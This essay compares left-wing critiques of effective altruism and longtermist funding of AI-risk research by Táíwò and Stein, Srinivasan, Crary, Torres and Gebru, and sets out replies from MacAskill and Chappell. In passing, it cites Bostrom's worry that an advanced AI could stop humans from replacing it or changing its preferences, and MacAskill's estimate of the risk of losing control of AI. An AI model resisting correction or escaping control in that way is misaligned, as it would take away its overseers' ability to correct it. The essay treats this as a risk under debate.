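# Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò and other left critics of longtermist priorities on AI risk

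## Táíwò's argument that rich donors have captured effective altruism

Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò is an American philosopher at Georgetown University who writes about colonialism, climate change and how privileged people take over political projects. He wrote *Elite Capture* and *Reconsidering Reparations*, both published in 2022, and is not the Cornell philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò. In November 2022 he and Joshua Stein, a postdoctoral researcher in business ethics at Georgetown, wrote a Guardian opinion article, *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?* They argued that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that had become a major funder of research on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence, let rich donors set its priorities, and they gave its spending on AI risk as an example. The philosophers Amia Srinivasan, Alice Crary and Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit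 Gebru have also criticised the movement from the left, for reasons that only partly match Táíwò and Stein's.

### Effective altruism, longtermism and FTX

Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of giving and working that do the most good. Chappell (2023), who defends EA in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, uses the definition "the project of trying to find the best ways of helping others". Its adherents became known for supporting cheap health measures in poor countries. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), the classic example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys and distributes mosquito nets that cost very little compared with the lives they can save. Some adherents also practise earning to give, taking a high-paying job to donate much of the income.

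Part of the movement later turned its attention to the far future. William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher and one of EA's founders, coined the word "longtermism" in 2017 for the idea that improving the long-run future is "a key moral priority of our time" (quoted in Steele 2022, *'Longtermism'*). In practice this has mainly meant reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Longtermists worry about nuclear war, biological weapons, and AI systems that seek power for themselves. They reason that because trillions of people may live in the future, even a small reduction in such a risk could matter more than a large benefit to people alive now.

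Sam Bankman-Fried was the most famous example of earning to give. MacAskill suggested the idea to him in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT. He went into securities trading and later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2022 he set up the FTX Future Fund to pay for longtermist work, and MIT Technology Review reported that it had made 262 grants and investments by June. MacAskill was one of the fund's advisers, and it committed $14 million to his main organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an article in the journal Radical Philosophy. FTX declared bankruptcy in mid-November. Mounk's *The Problem with Effective Altruism* recounts that Bankman-Fried had misappropriated much of the cash that customers had entrusted to the exchange. He is now serving 25 years for fraud and money laundering (Wenar 2024). Táíwò and Stein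 were writing in the first weeks of the scandal, when the fraud was still "alleged".

### The argument of the op-ed

Táíwò and Stein start from philanthropy in general, where "the haves give, the have-nots receive". A charity that strays too far from its benefactors' wishes can lose its funding, and very little stops those benefactors from dictating how the charity spends it. EA was supposed to reduce this problem by ranking causes by results, which gives its advisers grounds for telling a rich donor that his favourite project is a waste. Táíwò and Stein grant that the method improved on ordinary charity, citing unconditional cash transfers to poor people, through campaigns such as GiveDirectly, and work on global health, including pandemic preparedness.

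Táíwò and Stein argue that the culture EA built around its metrics never constrained the funders and even gave them "new tools", chiefly longtermism. They present longtermism as an extension of a familiar EA idea: if a person's birthplace should not affect how much we help them, neither should their date of birth. Some of the movement's leaders conclude from this that we should give priority to preventing unlikely catastrophes in the far future. Without trying to refute this reasoning, Táíwò and Stein write that "whatever longtermism's intellectual merits", it lets technology billionaires sink money into pet projects while appearing to act from a scientifically rigorous concern for humanity.

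They do not say exactly why the metrics stop constraining decisions at this point, but reporting in MIT Technology Review suggests an answer. GiveWell, a charity evaluator within the movement, calculated that it had directed over $187 million to malaria nets and medication in 2021, saving more than 36,000 lives. Outsiders can dispute such a figure, and have disputed GiveWell's case for deworming drugs. No comparable count exists for a grant to make future AI systems safe, so a donor who prefers that cause runs little risk of an embarrassing result.

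Táíwò and Stein note in their op-ed that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave $80 million in 2021 to study potential risks from advanced AI, its second-largest sum for any cause. It gave $30 million to the Against Malaria Foundation. They observe that nobody is sure what AI will do, whereas in 2020 there were about 241 million cases of malaria and 627,000 deaths from the disease. They call it "practically and morally dubious" to weigh public health now against a possible future of billions of digital people.

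Earning to give fits the same pattern, because a promise of future charity becomes a reason to keep accumulating wealth. Changpeng Zhao, founder of the crypto exchange Binance, had said that he would give away 99% of his $33 billion fortune before his death, and that he was keeping it for now so he could give more later. MacAskill recruited at MIT fraternities and acted as a go-between for two of the richest men in the world. Táíwò and Stein concede that courting such people made strategic sense for a movement that needed funds, but they say it also guaranteed that the movement's agenda would stay close to those people's interests and outlook.

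Táíwò and Stein suggest participatory funding as a remedy, which would give the people affected by a philanthropy's work a say in how it spends its money. They spend only two sentences on the idea and don't explain how it would work. Former effective altruists had already proposed structural reforms, including some similar ones, but Táíwò and Stein think the movement largely ignored these proposals.

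### What Táíwò and Stein argue for and what they assert

Most of the article is about who holds power, and here Táíwò and Stein do make an argument. Charities depend on their donors, EA depended on very few, and its leaders sought out more rich donors. This argument doesn't require longtermism to be false. Nor does it require the money to be badly spent, since spending it well doesn't make a billionaire any more accountable.

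The op-ed gives no example of a donor changing a decision. FTX is an odd case to choose, because there the philosopher recruited the donor and gave him the theory. EA's interest in AI also cannot have come from Bankman-Fried's billions, because it goes back to the movement's beginnings, when EA drew on early work at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. But money can shape a field without anyone giving orders, even if, as a defender could say, the donors adopted the movement's priorities and never had to impose their own. Luke Kemp, a researcher on existential risk who is himself a longtermist by some definitions, told MIT Technology Review that a small number of key funders, knowingly or not, "select for the ideas that most resonate" with their own wishes, and that researchers have to speak the funders' language to advance. This is one insider's testimony,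 but it describes the mechanism that the op-ed needs and leaves out. EA clearly depends on its donors, but the op-ed does not establish how far that has changed the movement's beliefs about AI.

The claim about opportunity cost (that the AI money should have gone to proven remedies) rests on the two sums and the malaria statistics, and the sums are selective. *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, by Karnofsky and Berger (2022), who then ran Open Philanthropy together, reported more than $400 million in recommended grants for the year, so the $80 million for AI was at most a fifth of the total. Open Philanthropy had announced $300 million in support for GiveWell's recommendations, up from $100 million the year before. The grants already made from it included $27 million to another charity, Malaria Consortium, for nets in two Nigerian states and $5 million to help health ministries in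 Ghana, Kenya and Malawi introduce a malaria vaccine. Táíwò and Stein rank AI second among the foundation's causes but do not name the first, which on these numbers was almost certainly global health.

The foundation did not put AI well ahead of the world's poor in 2021, though a reader who knew only the op-ed would probably think it had. But correcting the proportions does not answer the objection, because $80 million would have bought a great many nets. Showing that the money was misspent would require an estimate of how much good the next million dollars does in each field. EA's defenders have tried to make that estimate, but Táíwò and Stein do not attempt it. They also do not look at what the AI money paid for. Karnofsky and Berger list the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, technical research at Redwood Research, and an MIT project on trends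 in AI and computing. Some of this is ordinary policy work, and "pet projects" is not an obvious description of it.

The claims about power and about cost are also somewhat in tension. When Táíwò and Stein complain that EA neglects "proven, efficient solutions to imminent needs", they hold the movement to its own original standard, and a committed technocrat could agree with them. Participatory funding is a different standard, because people in a malarial district who controlled the budget might ask for nets, a clinic or a road. Nobody consulted them about either the $30 million or the $80 million.

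Táíwò and Stein write in their article that fraud in a crypto company, or billionaires' ulterior motives winning out over a movement's sincere ones, is "far more likely than a robot apocalypse" or the other remote dangers that effective altruists "pretend to be capable of managing". They assert this without citing an estimate or engaging with any argument for the risk. Even if the comparison were right, it would not decide much, since fraud is common and extinction could happen only once. They also assume that the danger is improbable and far off. The funder did not share this view, and Karnofsky had been drawing on Open Philanthropy's research to argue that this century could be the most important in human history.

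Stein gave somewhat more of a reason in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, his review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He praised MacAskill for raising "an enormous amount of money" and doing a great deal of good, but accused him of claiming expertise he did not have. His evidence comes from his own field, public health. MacAskill had presented Open Philanthropy's $100 million in funding for pandemic preparedness, which began in 2015, as a sign of longtermist foresight. Stein replied that scholars had been raising the danger since the mid-1990s and that President Bush had set out $7 billion to address it in 2005. Stein says the chapters on AI contain similar, severe mistakes but does not identify any, so his charge about AI rests on an analogy with pandemics.

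Táíwò had been more sympathetic to the worry ten months earlier. In *Welcoming Our Robot Overlords*, a column for The Nation, Táíwò (2022) wrote that some people worry about the rapid development of AI "and rightly so". He mentioned its use in surveillance, in spreading information and in weapons, and cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that a sufficiently sophisticated system could stop us from replacing it or changing its preferences. He then borrowed an argument from the philosopher Gabriele Contessa. On his account, something is a robot if it can pursue goals independently of a controller's will and supervision. Past a certain size, no manager can supervise everything a corporation does, and the managers answer to a board, which answers to shareholders, many of which are themselves companies. Large corporations are therefore robots, and they already run much of the world. On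 this view, the oil companies that spread climate denial to protect their business model were doing what Bostrom feared a machine would do.

Táíwò called this a "weird and outlandish take", and the column closed a half-joking series about who rules the world, so it deserves limited weight. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the line about the robot apocalypse. In January 2022 he treated uncontrollable, goal-directed systems as a real danger and complained only that people were looking for it in the wrong place.

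He does not seem to have returned to the subject. The only article after 2022 on The Nation's *Olúfémi O. Táíwò* page is an April 2025 review of a book on Socrates. When the radio programme Philosophy Talk invited him to look back on 2025 for *The Examined Year* (2025), he spoke about shamelessness, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan took the segment on AI hype. The op-ed is his only known direct comment on EA, and the one related piece is his Nation column on AI risk. Anything more has to be inferred from his books.

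### Elite capture and the long view

Táíwò and Stein say that EA's political culture invites "capture by the rich" without explaining the term, but its meaning can be inferred most easily from *Elite Capture*, a book Táíwò published that same year. As Rampant (2022) notes in a review, he uses "elite" for a relationship between a smaller group and a larger one in a particular setting. Elite capture occurs when the advantaged few take control of resources and institutions that could serve the many. The book's main case is identity politics. In *An Interview with Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò*, he told Benjamin Cohen that to understand why one version of identity politics circulates and another does not, you should look at who funds the television networks and research universities and who makes the decisions there. Táíwò and Stein's op-ed makes a similar complaint about research on AI, with grant-makers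 in place of the networks.

Táíwò's comments in the same interview limit what the complaint can prove. Critics often tell him that powerful people misuse identity politics, and he responds by asking them to name any political concept that the powerful could not turn to their own ends. By that reasoning, billionaires' support for longtermism is no special mark against it, since they may have captured a sound idea. This would explain why he and Stein could set aside the doctrine's merits, but it also means that they did not refute the case for working on AI risk.

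Táíwò warns Cohen that an institution can include people "cosmetically", by giving the public an advisory role or by holding town halls during working hours. He also rejects what he calls deference, the habit of finding someone from an oppressed group and adopting that person's political analysis. He wants people to take part in the decisions that shape their lives, so a foundation that added a few aid recipients to an advisory panel would probably not satisfy him.

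*Reconsidering Reparations* shows that Táíwò does not object to concern for the distant future. Political Research Associates' *Reconsidering Reparations* (2022) quotes a question he poses in the book: "What if building the just world was reparations?" Slavery and colonialism created a worldwide system that still sends advantages to some places and burdens to others, and Táíwò concludes that repair must also be worldwide. He calls this the constructive view. The sociologist Daniel Aldana Cohen, in *Reconsidering the Future*, reads it as leading in practice to large investments in global climate justice.

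A project of that size takes generations, and the book ends by asking readers to think of themselves as ancestors. Táíwò explained the idea in an interview with Stephenson (2025), *Thinking Like an Ancestor on a Burning Planet*. He had taken up planting trees and learned that raising the organic matter in soil by one percentage point in a decade is good progress, so anyone who hopes to leave their children decent soil must plan on that timescale. He takes a similar view of politics, in which we should relate what we do now to the rights of future people, and if we cannot win a just world in one generation, we can put the next in a position to carry on. He said the task at this stage "might just be to prevent the worst version of the world".

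A longtermist could have written that last sentence, since MacAskill also wants to keep the future open for people who may know better than we do. But Táíwò thinks future people have claims on us because they inherit a particular history of injustice, and he does not weigh their numbers against the needs of the living. He also differs on who should act. In the same interview he ridiculed the idea that the aides of a few lawmakers could negotiate a response to the climate crisis, and put his hopes in mass movements modelled on organised labour. He would presumably be just as sceptical of a foundation's programme officers, even if they were planning for the distant future.

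## How Srinivasan, Crary, Torres and Gebru differ from Táíwò

Táíwò and Stein could set aside the merits of longtermism because they were objecting to who funded it. Srinivasan, Crary, Torres and Gebru find fault with the doctrine itself, or with the moral method behind it, and would still object if the donors were honest. They disagree about what the fault is and about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

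### A calculation that flatters its users

In 2015, seven years before FTX collapsed, Srinivasan reviewed MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* for the London Review of Books in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*. She explains the book's method with some sympathy. MacAskill measures benefits in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in full health. Giving antiretroviral drugs to a 40-year-old with AIDS yields 6.5 QALYs and curing a blind 20-year-old yields 30, so the cure takes priority. He then asks how much good one more pound or one more doctor would add, and what would have happened anyway. Halfway through the book, Srinivasan set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly.

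Srinivasan objects that this reasoning takes the world's institutions as given. MacAskill's book barely discusses debt, trade, imperialism or the exploitation of labour, and considers only the individual giver's choices. MacAskill also asks givers to ignore their own attachments. He had hugged patients at a fistula hospital in Addis Ababa, but decided that donating to its main charity would be unfair to people he could help more cheaply elsewhere. Srinivasan thinks such chance ties are part of ethical life, and that the impersonal view may be the one that needs defending.

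Srinivasan concedes that nothing in principle stops EA from backing radical change. Its commitment to doing the most good might lead it to support "anti-capitalist revolution", and it could count justice or self-determination among the goods. Earning to give even has a revolutionary precedent in Engels, who worked at a Manchester mill to support Marx's writing. The practical obstacle is calculating a revolution's expected value. MacAskill valued one Oxford student's run for Parliament at £8 million, starting from the historical odds, about one in thirty, that a politically ambitious student on her course would become an MP. Nobody has such odds for a revolutionary, or a value for the society that might follow. Srinivasan argues that the further EA moves into politics, the less its method adds to ordinary judgement.

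She is more worried that people can use the model to hear what they already want to hear. Her example is existential risk, and in particular a sum by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He estimates that 10⁵² people (1 followed by 52 zeros) could live in the future if humanity learns to travel between the stars and run minds on computers. The sum then goes as follows:

- If the estimate has a 1% chance of being right, the expected number of future lives is 10⁵² × 10⁻² = 10⁵⁰.
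- A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰.
- Reducing the risk of losing that future by this amount is therefore worth 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ expected lives.

Srinivasan's review gives the answer as "a hundred billion times" the value of saving a billion people, which is only 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 10²⁰ lives. She took the error from her source, Bostrom's 2013 article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which gives the same figure even though its inputs yield 10²¹ times a billion lives. A reader raised the discrepancy on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *help me understand this expected value calculation*, and a commenter agreed that Bostrom's result was too low by a factor of ten billion.

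The mistake doesn't change Bostrom's conclusion, which is worrying. If an answer can be wrong by a factor of ten billion without changing anyone's decision, modest improvements in the evidence won't change that decision either. The calculation also gives no reason to prefer AI to other causes. Bostrom himself writes that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its indirect effect on existential risk, good or bad, than through the lives themselves. By that reasoning, mosquito nets or schools could have astronomical value too, and a donor must still judge which project lowers the risk most. The calculation doesn't help with that judgement, so a software billionaire's preference for problems about computers could easily influence the choice.

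Srinivasan's objection has less force against a more modest version of Bostrom's argument in the same article. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, there will be about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, without space travel or digital minds. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth 100 million lives. Bostrom also calls his priority on existential risk a rule of thumb and accepts that there are other moral ends. Srinivasan doesn't ask how likely an AI catastrophe is. Even if people in Silicon Valley enjoy believing that their work is supremely important, the belief could be true.

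### Whether better donors would help

Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School for Social Research, rejects Srinivasan's concession. Her *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021) begins with the institutional critique, the objection that EA treats symptoms of injustice and leaves the institutions that cause it in place. Effective altruists reply that social movements have consequences too, so EA can evaluate them with help from historians and political theorists. Crary thinks this reply overlooks a philosophical problem. Effective altruists judge from a detached standpoint, from which they claim to compare wellbeing anywhere. But on her view, values are part of the social world, and people can recognise an injustice only if they are sensitive to its history and to what its victims have suffered. She argues that assessors who give up every particular standpoint cannot understand what a social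 movement is fighting, and that no new metric will fix this. She calls the combination of the institutional and philosophical objections the composite critique.

Crary's main example comes from animal charities. In 2019 Animal Charity Evaluators, an EA-affiliated rating group, recommended eight organisations that work on farmed animals. Six of them mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. The group said it was more confident in its estimates of short-term welfare gains than in its estimates of the long-term effects of changing the system. This fits Crary's account, but it equally fits the simpler explanation that short-term effects are easier to measure. The other two organisations aimed at structural change, so the group evidently saw some merit in it. Crary also allows that welfare reforms might hasten the end of factory farming.

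Crary extended the argument to the far future in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023). Longtermists reject the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding happy people to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. If every additional happy life makes the world better, extinction would mean the loss of trillions of such lives. Crary argues that nobody can sensibly ask in the abstract whether adding happy people is good, so she doesn't defend neutrality either. Her argument would make the longtermists' calculations meaningless whatever numbers they used.

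Crary uses climate change to show what she thinks is at stake in practice. MacAskill and his fellow longtermist Toby Ord rank it below AI and engineered pathogens because it is less likely to kill everyone. Ord argues that environmental damage is more likely to cause extinction indirectly, through political instability, than directly. Crary doesn't see why this makes the damage less urgent. She suspects that rogue AI ranks higher partly because it looks like a problem longtermists could solve with their existing tools. Meanwhile, people are dying from a warming climate, and the harm falls mostly on groups that earlier injustices made vulnerable.

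She calls press criticism of longtermism's donors "correct as far as it goes" but "desperately incomplete", because an uncritical attitude to political and economic institutions is part of longtermism's "philosophical DNA". Fraud by a donor is "a sideshow". Her verdict also applies to much of what Táíwò and Stein wrote. On this account, billionaires had no need to capture the movement, since its doctrine already left unquestioned how they had become rich. This explanation fits MacAskill's recruitment of Bankman-Fried better than capture does. It also suggests that participatory funding would achieve little if the participants all kept comparing projects by the same measure.

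Crary's argument, however, depends on a disputed view of moral knowledge. A reader who thinks a detached observer can recognise exploitation could accept her account of capitalism and conclude only that EA should hire more historians.

In an April 2026 talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) argues that longtermism lets the leaders of AI companies present the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level ability in most or all domains, as a gift to humanity. She quotes Elon Musk saying of his businesses, "They are philanthropy." She also doubts that the companies are close to AGI. She argues that to improve itself, a language model would need agency, the ability to step back from an impulse to believe or do something and ask whether it should. She sees no clear reason to expect this of language models, and calls the hope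 that it will simply emerge more religious than scientific.

This is Crary's weakest argument about AI. Companies already use language models as agents that carry out long tasks. Agency in her sense may matter to whether a machine thinks as we do, but a system can write code for its successor or do damage without reflecting on its reasons.

Her remedies go well beyond reforming grant-making. She wants to keep private money out of journalism, politics and education, and to protect universities, especially the humanities and social sciences, as places where people study society using non-quantitative methods.

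### The ancestry of longtermism

Émile P. Torres worked on existential risk for years as a longtermist, then broke with the movement for reasons given in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 event with Timnit Gebru. Reading scholars who weren't white men made the longtermists' high-tech utopia look impoverished to Torres. Torres also studied population ethics and found the arguments too weak for ideas that were reaching the United Nations and technology billionaires. The history of utopian movements alarmed Torres more, because if people expect a utopia and judge every act by its results, it is hard to say what they would refuse to do to bring it about. Torres quotes Bostrom's description of the worst disasters of the twentieth century as "mere ripples" on the great sea of life.

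None of these reasons implies that advanced AI is safe. While still a longtermist, Torres wondered how to persuade the eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to take superintelligence seriously. Torres has since written a history of Western thinking about human extinction, and claims to be "a passionate advocate" of long-term thinking. But Torres rejects the duty to settle the universe and fill it with as many happy people as possible. On one estimate that Torres cites, 10⁵⁸ people could live in the future, while 1.3 billion live in multidimensional poverty now. The poor make almost no difference to a total that includes both groups. Torres would rather think about how we store nuclear waste or what climate we leave behind, which is close to Táíwò's idea of thinking like an ancestor.

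Torres and Gebru invented the label TESCREAL for the family of ideologies that they see behind the pursuit of AGI. The letters stand for:

- transhumanism, the hope of radically enhancing human beings through technology
- extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, which emerged around 1990
- singularitarianism, which looks forward to an AI that improves itself until it far surpasses us
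- cosmism, which adds the settlement and re-engineering of space
- rationalism, a movement to make human reasoning as good as possible
- effective altruism and longtermism

Torres uses Bostrom to show how closely these movements overlap. Bostrom is a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement and helped found longtermism, and his Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

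Torres and Gebru argued in a 2024 paper that the values behind much of the drive for AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, sets out this thesis on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Early eugenicists tried to control who had children, and Torres describes transhumanism as a later version that relies on genetic engineering and other technologies. On this view, the people who want to accelerate AI and the "doomers" who fear it belong together because, although they disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone, they share a vision of the future if it does not.

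In her talk, Crary concludes from several dates that longtermism came before EA. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before Ord and MacAskill named their movement. Ord was working with Bostrom by 2006 and was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009. If Crary is right, "capture" is a misleading word for what happened.

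But these dates show only that the people involved knew one another and read the same blogs. A malaria charity isn't eugenicist just because some of its supporters are transhumanists, and the chance of an AI disaster doesn't depend on who first worried about it. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative at all.

Torres (2026) returns to the subject of money in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, published in September. Torres describes the AI company Anthropic as "basically an EA organization" and predicts that its stock market flotation will bring EA billions of dollars. Torres also recalls that effective altruists praised Bankman-Fried's modest habits while he lived in a $35 million penthouse, and that an EA umbrella organisation paid $18.5 million for what Torres calls a castle in Oxfordshire. These stories damage the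 movement's reputation but have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

Anthropic's flotation matters more for Táíwò's argument. Bankman-Fried made his fortune in cryptocurrency, but he also had a commercial interest in AI. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that Anthropic had received hundreds of millions of dollars, most of it from him. Donors who grew rich on Anthropic's shares would be paying for research into the risks of the company's own product. If the money arrives as Torres expects, it will be a clearer test of capture than FTX was.

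### Present harms and the "machine god"

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies bias in AI systems, and says that Google fired her over her concerns about language models. At the Truthdig event she recalled someone explaining EA's interest in AI to her more than ten years earlier. The argument was that even if there were only a minute chance of building a superintelligence, and a minute chance that it would want to destroy us, stopping it would matter most because so many people could live in the future. Gebru thought this argument, an informal version of Bostrom's calculation, was ridiculous. She dislikes ranking every cause by one calculation, because it turns people into abstractions and cuts givers off from the community around them. By her account, the doctrine also suits the rich, because billionaires who are told to devote their intellect and money to saving humanity are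 excused from thinking about the workers they exploit.

Gebru has particular workers in mind. Kenyans who filtered ChatGPT's output found the material traumatic, and one said he had lost his family because of five months of this work. Companies take artists' work to train systems that may replace the artists. Facial recognition has led to false accusations of crimes, and governments use AI against refugees at their borders. Gebru wants action on labour and data before anything else. She complains that when CNN asked Hinton about her concerns, he called them minuscule beside his own. His remark shows how one famous scientist ranks the two problems, but it doesn't show that worry about extinction has taken money or attention away from the workers.

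The 2024 paper contains a technical argument that Táíwò and Stein do not make. According to its abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, engineers can use standard principles to evaluate a system with a specific application, but nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. For example, a tester can list the texts a translation program will have to handle and the errors that matter, but nobody could write such a list for a machine that is supposed to do everything. According to Jaiswal's summary of the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), the remedy is to build well-scoped systems instead.

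This is a good reason not to build AGI, and it puts Gebru closer to some of her opponents than she would like. Yudkowsky also wants AI companies to stop, but he thinks they might succeed in building a superintelligence, while she thinks they are selling a fantasy.

Gebru presses this second point in her most recent statements. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, reports that President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed voluntary AI safety standards in late September 2026. Two days later, in an interview about the companies' motives, Gebru, who had just won a Right Livelihood Award, called claims of existential risk overblown and described what was happening as "regulatory capture" (Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, 2026). She said executives market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent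 and lobby to regulate themselves so that nobody holds them liable under existing law.

Gebru was blunter on a podcast in November, where she said that "magical machine gods don't exist" (Duran 2026, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*). When journalists ask how she knows, she replies that they are asking the wrong person, presumably meaning that the burden of proof lies with those who predict such machines. She takes the billionaires' warnings to mean that AI will bring utopia if they control it and an apocalypse if somebody else does. She thinks the plans to take OpenAI and Anthropic public gave them another reason to talk this way.

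This account fits Musk fairly well. He signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development and announced his own AI company soon afterwards. It does not fit Bengio, who Gebru said at the Truthdig event had never belonged to the TESCREAL world. She struggled to explain why he had come to share its fears. Her description of today's systems doesn't show that those fears are unfounded either, because a faulty machine can do enormous harm if people give it enough to control.

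### The five critics compared

| Critic | Main target | View of longtermist ethics | Is AI catastrophe a real danger? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Táíwò (with Stein) | Rich donors' control of EA | Leaves its merits aside | Calls it remote in the op-ed, but shares the worry in an earlier column | Participatory funding |
| Srinivasan | A method that takes institutions as given | Distrusts its impersonal viewpoint and its sums | Treats it as hypothetical without estimating it | No specific reform; wants philosophers to examine how power works |
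| Crary | A detached moral method that suits the powerful | Thinks its calculations are empty | Doubts that language models will lead to AGI | Keep private money out of politics, journalism and education; protect universities |
| Torres | Longtermism's utopian values and their history | Thinks its arguments are weak and could justify violence | Publicised the danger as a longtermist, and did not leave because of doubts about it | Care for future generations without trying to maximise their number |
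| Gebru | The race to build AGI | Calls it a secular religion that suits billionaires | No | Build well-scoped systems; protect workers and data; apply existing law |

All five object that a few very rich people have too much say over which problems count as humanity's most urgent, and that present injustice gets lower priority as a result. They disagree about AI itself. A reader who accepted Torres's criticisms could still want governments to spend heavily on preventing an AI catastrophe, whereas Gebru would regard much of that money as spent on a threat that does not exist.

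## The case for putting AI catastrophe first

William MacAskill now ranks AI first among the world's problems. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, Mounk asked him to order four threats, and he put pandemics second, nuclear war third and climate change last. He thinks AI will probably create enormous challenges in the next decade or two. People could lose control of AI systems, a small group could use AI to seize power, or AI could make it easier to design new pathogens. He puts the chance of losing control in a way that involves mass violence or harm at between 1% and 10%. That makes him an optimist among people who work on the problem, many of whom would say about one in three. He denies that these are "long-term issues", because forecasters with good records expect AI to match humans at essentially every cognitive task by the early 2030s.

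MacAskill also considers how much others are already doing. He estimates that donors give about $10 billion a year to work on climate change, and perhaps a thirtieth or a hundredth of that to work focused on AI. Work on climate change had a successful movement behind it from the 1970s, and he wants a similar one for AI. His argument is a reasonable answer to Crary's complaint that longtermists rank climate change too low, if the question is where the next dollar should go, but it doesn't address her point about injustice.

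Neither MacAskill in that interview nor Chappell in his paper mentions Táíwò and Stein. They reply to Crary, Srinivasan or critics in general, and only some of their replies also apply to Táíwò and Stein's arguments. Effective altruists did discuss the op-ed online. One suggested that billionaires should give their money to Open Philanthropy and stay out of its decisions. Another answered that this only moves control from one billionaire to a very small board.

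### Systemic change and the burden of proof

Chappell responds to the institutional critique by arguing that if a critic's total evidence suggests that working for systemic change would do more good, in expectation, than safer projects, EA's principles already favour systemic change. If the evidence doesn't suggest this, the critic has no grounds for preferring systemic change. The evidence need not come from randomised trials. Someone who believes that civil rights activism greatly improved society can cite that record in favour of similar activism today, though any estimate will be rough. Chappell asks why nobody could estimate the harms of racism when effective altruists are willing to estimate the harm of human extinction.

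In The Politic's *An Interview with William MacAskill, Founding Member of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill gave examples of political work that the movement supports. He said that Open Philanthropy had funded work on immigration, criminal justice and macroeconomic policy, and that on his recommendation it had given a grant to a group that campaigns for voting reform. He was more demanding about inequality. MIT Technology Review reports that in 2018 he wanted an argument that some particular way of opposing it was "actually going to be the best thing to do".

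The magazine responds that such a standard favours projects that fit EA's calculations and penalises charities with longer or more complicated strategies. It quotes Farhad Ebrahimi, whose Chorus Foundation works on climate change by helping the places it hits hardest to gain political and economic power. He asks why a donor wouldn't let communities like these build their own power, and calls EA's approach "very 'benevolent dictator'". His foundation plans to give away all its money and close. His approach resembles the participatory funding that Táíwò and Stein wanted, and it doesn't require communities to prove first that their choices are the best in the world.

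MacAskill partly concedes the point. When The Politic asked him about EA's biggest weakness, he said that its members often treat doing the most good as a purely technical question and overlook the ethical assumptions in their analysis. If so, asking someone to show that something is "the best thing to do" also means asking them to accept those assumptions.

Chappell denies that EA has to favour what it can measure. He argues that if such a bias does harm, people who want to do the most good must correct for it, and that EA's funders evidently can, because they pay for speculative work on existential risk. He is right about AI. But if funders will back an educated guess about AI, a lack of measurements can't be their reason for refusing to back one about organised labour. They may have judged that labour offers worse odds. If not, something else explains the refusal, and Táíwò and Stein suggest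 what it is.

An individual donor who looks only at what one contribution adds will also pass over mass movements such as unions, because the first thousand members may achieve little and the ten-thousandth a great deal. Chappell expects that a large EA grant-maker would pay for a big push if it saw compelling evidence of disproportionate benefits. But he gives no example, and whether grant-makers that depend on a few donors would behave this way is the point in dispute.

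As a compromise, Chappell suggests that people who put justice first could meet their special obligations, provided these are limited, and then follow EA's principles with whatever they have left. He imagines an American who feels bound to protect compatriots from racism before protecting Nigerians from malaria. This would not suit Táíwò, whose worldwide project of repair would include Nigerians from the start. An obligation that large might leave nothing for EA's principles. Táíwò might still want to buy malaria nets, but he would presumably want Nigerians to share in the decision.

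### Donors' motives and donors' power

Chappell thinks hostility to billionaires should not count against EA. Since billionaires exist, he argues, it is better that they spend their money well than badly, and people can advise them while also trying to change the system that made them rich. The philosopher Chiara Cordelli argues that people with illegitimate fortunes are not entitled to dispose of them as they like. Chappell thinks this helps EA, because it suggests that such people must give where the money does the most good. But if the money isn't rightfully theirs, it is not obvious why they should choose the advisers either.

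The op-ed's main charge is that dependence on a few billionaires might distort EA's organisations and culture. Chappell mentions this worry in a footnote but sets it aside as beyond the scope of his paper.

A belief can be true even if it benefits the people who fund it. Drug companies, for example, profit from the true belief that vaccines work. Some effective altruists who discussed Srinivasan's review online also disputed her account of their motives. One member said that the people around the movement's early organisations had mostly started with global poverty, that hardly any had a background in technology, and that arguments about AI persuaded them over several years. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that they were flattering themselves about their work.

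It doesn't address Táíwò and Stein's complaint, which is about power. They could accept that AI is as dangerous as MacAskill believes and still object that the people who fund research on it are accountable to nobody.

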